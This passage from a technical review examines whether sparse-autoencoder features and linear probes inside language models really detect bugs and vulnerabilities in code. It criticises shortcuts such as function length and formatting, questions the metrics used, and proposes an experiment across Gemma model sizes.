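For each layer, the team measured how much every entry's activation changed between the buggy and repaired versions of a function. They averaged the absolute changes over the training pairs and kept the entries with the largest averages. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then used these entries to classify each function as buggy or repaired.

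The features from Gemma beat all the baselines on all three collections. The baselines included word-frequency classifiers, a fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT, and two fine-tuned sizes of ModernBERT, a newer encoder.

The best F1 on HumanEval, 0.67, is no higher than flagging every function would give. The GitBug-Java test set, a fifth of the data, contains only about 36 functions, so one prediction changes accuracy by almost 3 percentage points.

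The selection rule also favours entries that react to any edit. Suppose an entry's activation rises by 1 in half of the repairs and falls by 1 in the other half. Its average absolute change is 1, which could rank it near the top of the list, even though you can't tell from the direction of the change which version has the bug. A high rank therefore doesn't show that an entry represents bugs, although the random forest can learn to ignore entries like this one.

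Melo and colleagues describe two entries in detail. Entry 6111 in GPT-2 Small was most active where a function joins the parts of a database address. The buggy version adds a slash even when there is no database name, and the repaired version adds it only when there is a name. Both versions join the parts, so an entry for joining strings would be active in both. Entry 1987, from Gemma's first layer, responded to a condition that chooses between quotation marks. At the first layer, attention has combined information from different tokens only once, so this entry probably doesn't represent much of what the code does.

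The team thinks these examples show meaningful distinctions between buggy and correct code, but warns that the features may reflect superficial patterns such as token statistics. It cites earlier work in which feature dictionaries for transformers with random weights looked about as interpretable as those for trained transformers.

In a related experiment, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that predict whether the Python program the model is about to write will pass its tests. The best predictor of correct programs was a clearly shallow feature that responded to formatting. Only 36.2% of the programs it marked as correct were correct, because it also marked well-formatted programs that were wrong.

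Melo and colleagues had pairs of buggy and fixed functions, but they scored each function separately instead of measuring how often the buggy version ranked above its own fix. The features outperformed word frequencies, which suggests that they contain more than vocabulary. But Melo and colleagues did not compare the features with code metrics or test them on functions of similar length. The results also provide little evidence about the effect of model size, because GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B differ in architecture, pretraining data and dictionary.

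### Vulnerability signals that are present but weak

*SAGE* starts from the idea that language models do represent vulnerabilities, but too weakly for a classifier that reads the last layer. Its decomposition of a function's activation vector at layer $l$ has three parts:

$$h_l(x) = s_l + \alpha_l(x)\,v_l + r_l(x).$$

Here $s_l$ is the average vector over all functions, and $v_l$ is the average for vulnerable functions minus the average for safe ones. $\alpha_l(x)$ measures how far function $x$ lies from the overall average in the direction of $v_l$, and $r_l(x)$ is the remainder. In the deep layers of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, $v_l$ was less than 5% as long as $s_l$. The team concludes that information about what the code generally does overwhelms the vulnerability signal.

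But a small ratio doesn't show that the signal is hard to read. Suppose each vector is a single number that averages 101 for vulnerable functions and 99 for safe ones, and varies by only about 0.1 within each class. The ratio is 2%, yet a threshold at 100 separates the classes perfectly. Subtracting 90 from every number would raise the ratio to 20% without making the classes easier to separate.

The team's other measure, a signal-to-noise ratio, does capture separation. It is the squared distance between the two class averages along $v_l$, divided by the sum of the within-class variances. In all four models, this ratio peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the end. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-7B, where a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.654 at layer 19 to 0.604 at layer 27. Reading a middle layer therefore seems sensible.

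Neither measure reveals what the signal consists of. A difference between class averages includes everything that differs on average between vulnerable and safe functions. Here are invented averages for two quantities in a model's vectors:

| | Logarithm of length | Missing bounds check |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 6.2 | 0.30 |
| Safe functions | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| Difference ($v_l$) | 1.2 | 0.10 |

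The direction $v_l$ reflects function length almost entirely, so a long function gets a high $\alpha_l$ even if it is safe, and a short one gets a low $\alpha_l$ even if it is vulnerable. The team calls the decomposition descriptive and says $v_l$ need not correspond to a single underlying cause.

### Training the dictionary on labels

To strengthen the signal, the team trains a sparse autoencoder and a linear classifier together. The language model itself stays fixed. The dictionary has 16 times as many entries as the activation vector has numbers, and its loss has three terms:

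$$\text{reconstruction error} + 0.5 \times \text{share of active entries} + \text{classification loss}.$$

The second term is a smooth approximation of a count, which training can't minimise directly. Activations below a learned threshold become zero and the rest keep their full size, so the penalty doesn't shrink signals that are already weak.

An ordinary dictionary learns without labels, but training with a classification loss favours any entry that predicts the label. In BigVul, functions that security fixes changed often contain trailing spaces. An entry for trailing spaces would therefore lower this loss, probably by more than an entry for missing bounds checks.

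The team doesn't claim to have eliminated shortcuts. It expects the penalty on active entries, the removal of near-duplicates and testing on data from other sources to discourage them. But length or trailing spaces may need only a few entries, so the penalty offers little protection against them. About 220 entries were enough to recover 95% of the method's best performance, which is as consistent with a small set of shortcuts as with a small set of flaws.

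The main comparisons use CodeLlama 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for Llama 3.1 and a prompted commercial model. The distances come from the published recall and balanced accuracy, again on the assumption that each detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width:

| Method | BigVul MCC | BigVul distance | PrimeVul MCC | PrimeVul distance |
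|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | 0.265 | 1.82 | 0.119 | 1.02 |
| Linear probe | 0.418 | 1.92 | 0.162 | 1.34 |
| Dictionary trained without labels | 0.598 | 2.32 | 0.180 | 1.21 |
| Dictionary trained with labels | 0.751 | 2.92 | 0.216 | 1.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.183 | 0.91 | 0.143 | 1.36 |

On PrimeVul, the label-trained dictionary has the best MCC but separates the classes hardly better than a linear probe on the same model. It catches 32% of the vulnerable functions and flags 3.4% of the safe ones, while the probe catches 77% and flags 27%. MCC penalizes the probe's many false alarms, so most of the improvement probably comes from a stricter threshold. (The highest published MCC on PrimeVul, 0.2375 for CodeLlama, doesn't fit that model's precision and recall, which give about 0.218.)

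The gain on BigVul is much larger, and a different threshold can't explain it. But BigVul is also the dataset with trailing spaces, and if the team's cleaned version kept them, the dictionary may have amplified that clue. Running the test functions through a code formatter would be a quick way to check. BigVul's larger training set (16,296 functions, compared with 9,157 for PrimeVul) could also have contributed.

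A third dataset, PreciseBugs, contains newer bugs in 13 languages. Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 did no better than guessing on it, and the label-trained dictionary reached an MCC of only 0.118. Many of the files are too long for the models, so where possible the team kept only the 4,096 tokens around the known bug or repair, which a detector in real use could not do.

The team did not compare its detector with one based on code metrics, nor did it match functions by length or score fix pairs. Simple baselines could be hard to beat. The method's F1 on PrimeVul was 22.6% to 23.9% across the four language models, whereas Bian and colleagues' word-frequency classifier reached about 27% on a somewhat different version of the data.

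### Whether the signal grows with model size

In fine-tuned CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder models, neither the signal-to-noise ratio nor the detection scores improved much with model size. *SAGE* attributes this to larger models focusing more on general meaning, which hides the signs of a vulnerability.

This explanation is speculative. It rests partly on commercial models having lower MCCs than the label-trained dictionary, but by the bell-curve estimate, Claude Opus 4.5 separated the PrimeVul classes as well as the dictionary did without any training on the dataset, and its MCC was lower because it flagged 38% of the safe functions. Also, if $v_l$ is mostly length, a constant signal-to-noise ratio may only mean that models of every size represent length about equally clearly.

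Pairs of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions provide a better comparison. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, by the same lead author as the Java study, also computes a direction from class averages, but tests it on such pairs in C. The vulnerable version lay further along this direction in 85.9% of pairs for 7-billion-parameter models from three families, and in 85.6% for models from the same families with 13 to 15 billion parameters.

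The team also removed the part of each activation that a regression on length could predict, then trained linear probes to classify single functions. These are the highest AUROCs at any layer:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 2 | 0.644 (7 billion) | 0.641 (15 billion) |
| CodeLlama | 0.644 (7 billion) | 0.646 (13 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.654 (7 billion) | 0.646 (14 billion) |

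The 95% intervals extend about 0.017 either way, so size made no visible difference. But the model sizes differ by only a factor of two, and the models weren't fine-tuned for vulnerability detection, so the result can't explain a contrast between fine-tuned detectors with 125 million and 7 billion parameters.

The published length-corrected figures are for single functions, not pairs, where length can be a much stronger clue. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection, always picking the shorter version as vulnerable would rank 87.5% of pairs correctly. Vulnerable versions in the C dataset are instead 20% longer on average, but a rule based on length might still work there.

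A direction learned from memory-safety flaws correctly ranked most pairs with other kinds of flaw. This could mean that the models represent insecure code in general, but the direction may instead reflect something general about code changes, such as the kind of code that repairs add, as the probe by Cichoń and Dmitruk apparently did. The team says that telling these possibilities apart would require comparable pairs from ordinary refactoring, which are scarce for C.

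### An experiment on detectors of several sizes

A direct test would extract features from detectors that differ only in model size, identify the features that follow code size, and remove them to see how the predictions change. Researchers have not yet run this experiment on vulnerability detectors, but the dictionaries for it exist. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Each model's dictionaries come in the same two sizes, about 16,000 and 262,000 entries, and use the Matryoshka design, which was better at removing shortcuts in tests by Karvonen and colleagues.

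*Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers dictionaries for several sizes of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but the larger models have larger dictionaries, from about 32,000 entries at 2 billion parameters to 80,000 at 27 billion. Feature splitting in the larger dictionaries could therefore be mistaken for an effect of model size.

Researchers would first fine-tune all five Gemma models on PrimeVul with the same input limit and repeat the commit test from Weissberg and colleagues. The existing dictionaries describe the models before fine-tuning, so researchers would need to check that the dictionaries still reconstruct the detectors' activations. If not, they would need to train the dictionaries further, without labels, so that the dictionaries don't pick up shortcuts the detectors don't use.

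The next step is to regress each entry's activation on the 23 metrics and the logarithm of token length, and to test the fit on held-out functions. The regression has to allow for nonlinear relationships, because a linear fit would barely detect that an entry active only for functions of 100 to 200 tokens depends entirely on length. Running the regression with and without token length would also identify entries that respond to text the metrics don't measure, such as comments.

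To see how much these entries matter, suppose the classification head is a single linear layer with weights $w$, and the dictionary reconstructs the vector that the head reads. If entry $i$ has direction $d_i$ and its activation changes by $\Delta h_i$ after an edit, the detector's score before conversion to a probability changes by

$$\Delta z = \sum_{i \in \text{size}} \Delta h_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \sum_{i \notin \text{size}} \Delta h_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot \Delta e.$$

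The first sum covers the entries that track the metrics or length, the second covers all other entries, and $\Delta e$ is the change in the part of the vector that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. The variance of the first sum measures how much size-related features move the output, which R² alone doesn't measure.

For earlier layers, researchers would set the size-related entries to zero, run the rest of the network and measure the change in $z$. They could also check whether the detector improves on test functions where length no longer predicts the label. Karvonen and colleagues score such a removal as

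$$S = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the misleading correlation. If removal raises accuracy from 58% to 61% and the ideal is 64%, $S$ is 0.5. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), removing such features improved biased classifiers built on models with 70 million and 2 billion parameters, so the method can work at quite different sizes.

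Removing any feature can damage a network, so each removal needs a control. When Tahimic and Cheng removed a direction linked to correct code from Gemma 2 2B, the model failed on 83.6% of the problems it had previously solved, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated direction. Without the first direction, it often wrote only comments or nothing at all. That direction was evidently important for writing code, but this doesn't show that it represents correctness. In the vulnerability experiment, the controls should be random entries that are active about as often and as strongly as the removed ones.

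The possible results for the larger detectors would point to different explanations:

| Size-related entries | Other entries | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Move the output as much as in small detectors | Move it more | R² fell, but sensitivity to code size did not |
| Move the output less | The most influential follow names, comments or layout | Simple features outside the 23 metrics |
| Move the output less | The most influential separate fix pairs of equal length, even after renaming and reformatting | Deeper analysis |

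The experiment could still be inconclusive if the dictionary misses too much. If $w \cdot \Delta e$ accounts for most of the change in a large detector's score, the features that matter may be in the part the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Researchers would then have to rely on direct edits to the code, such as padding a function with unused variables.
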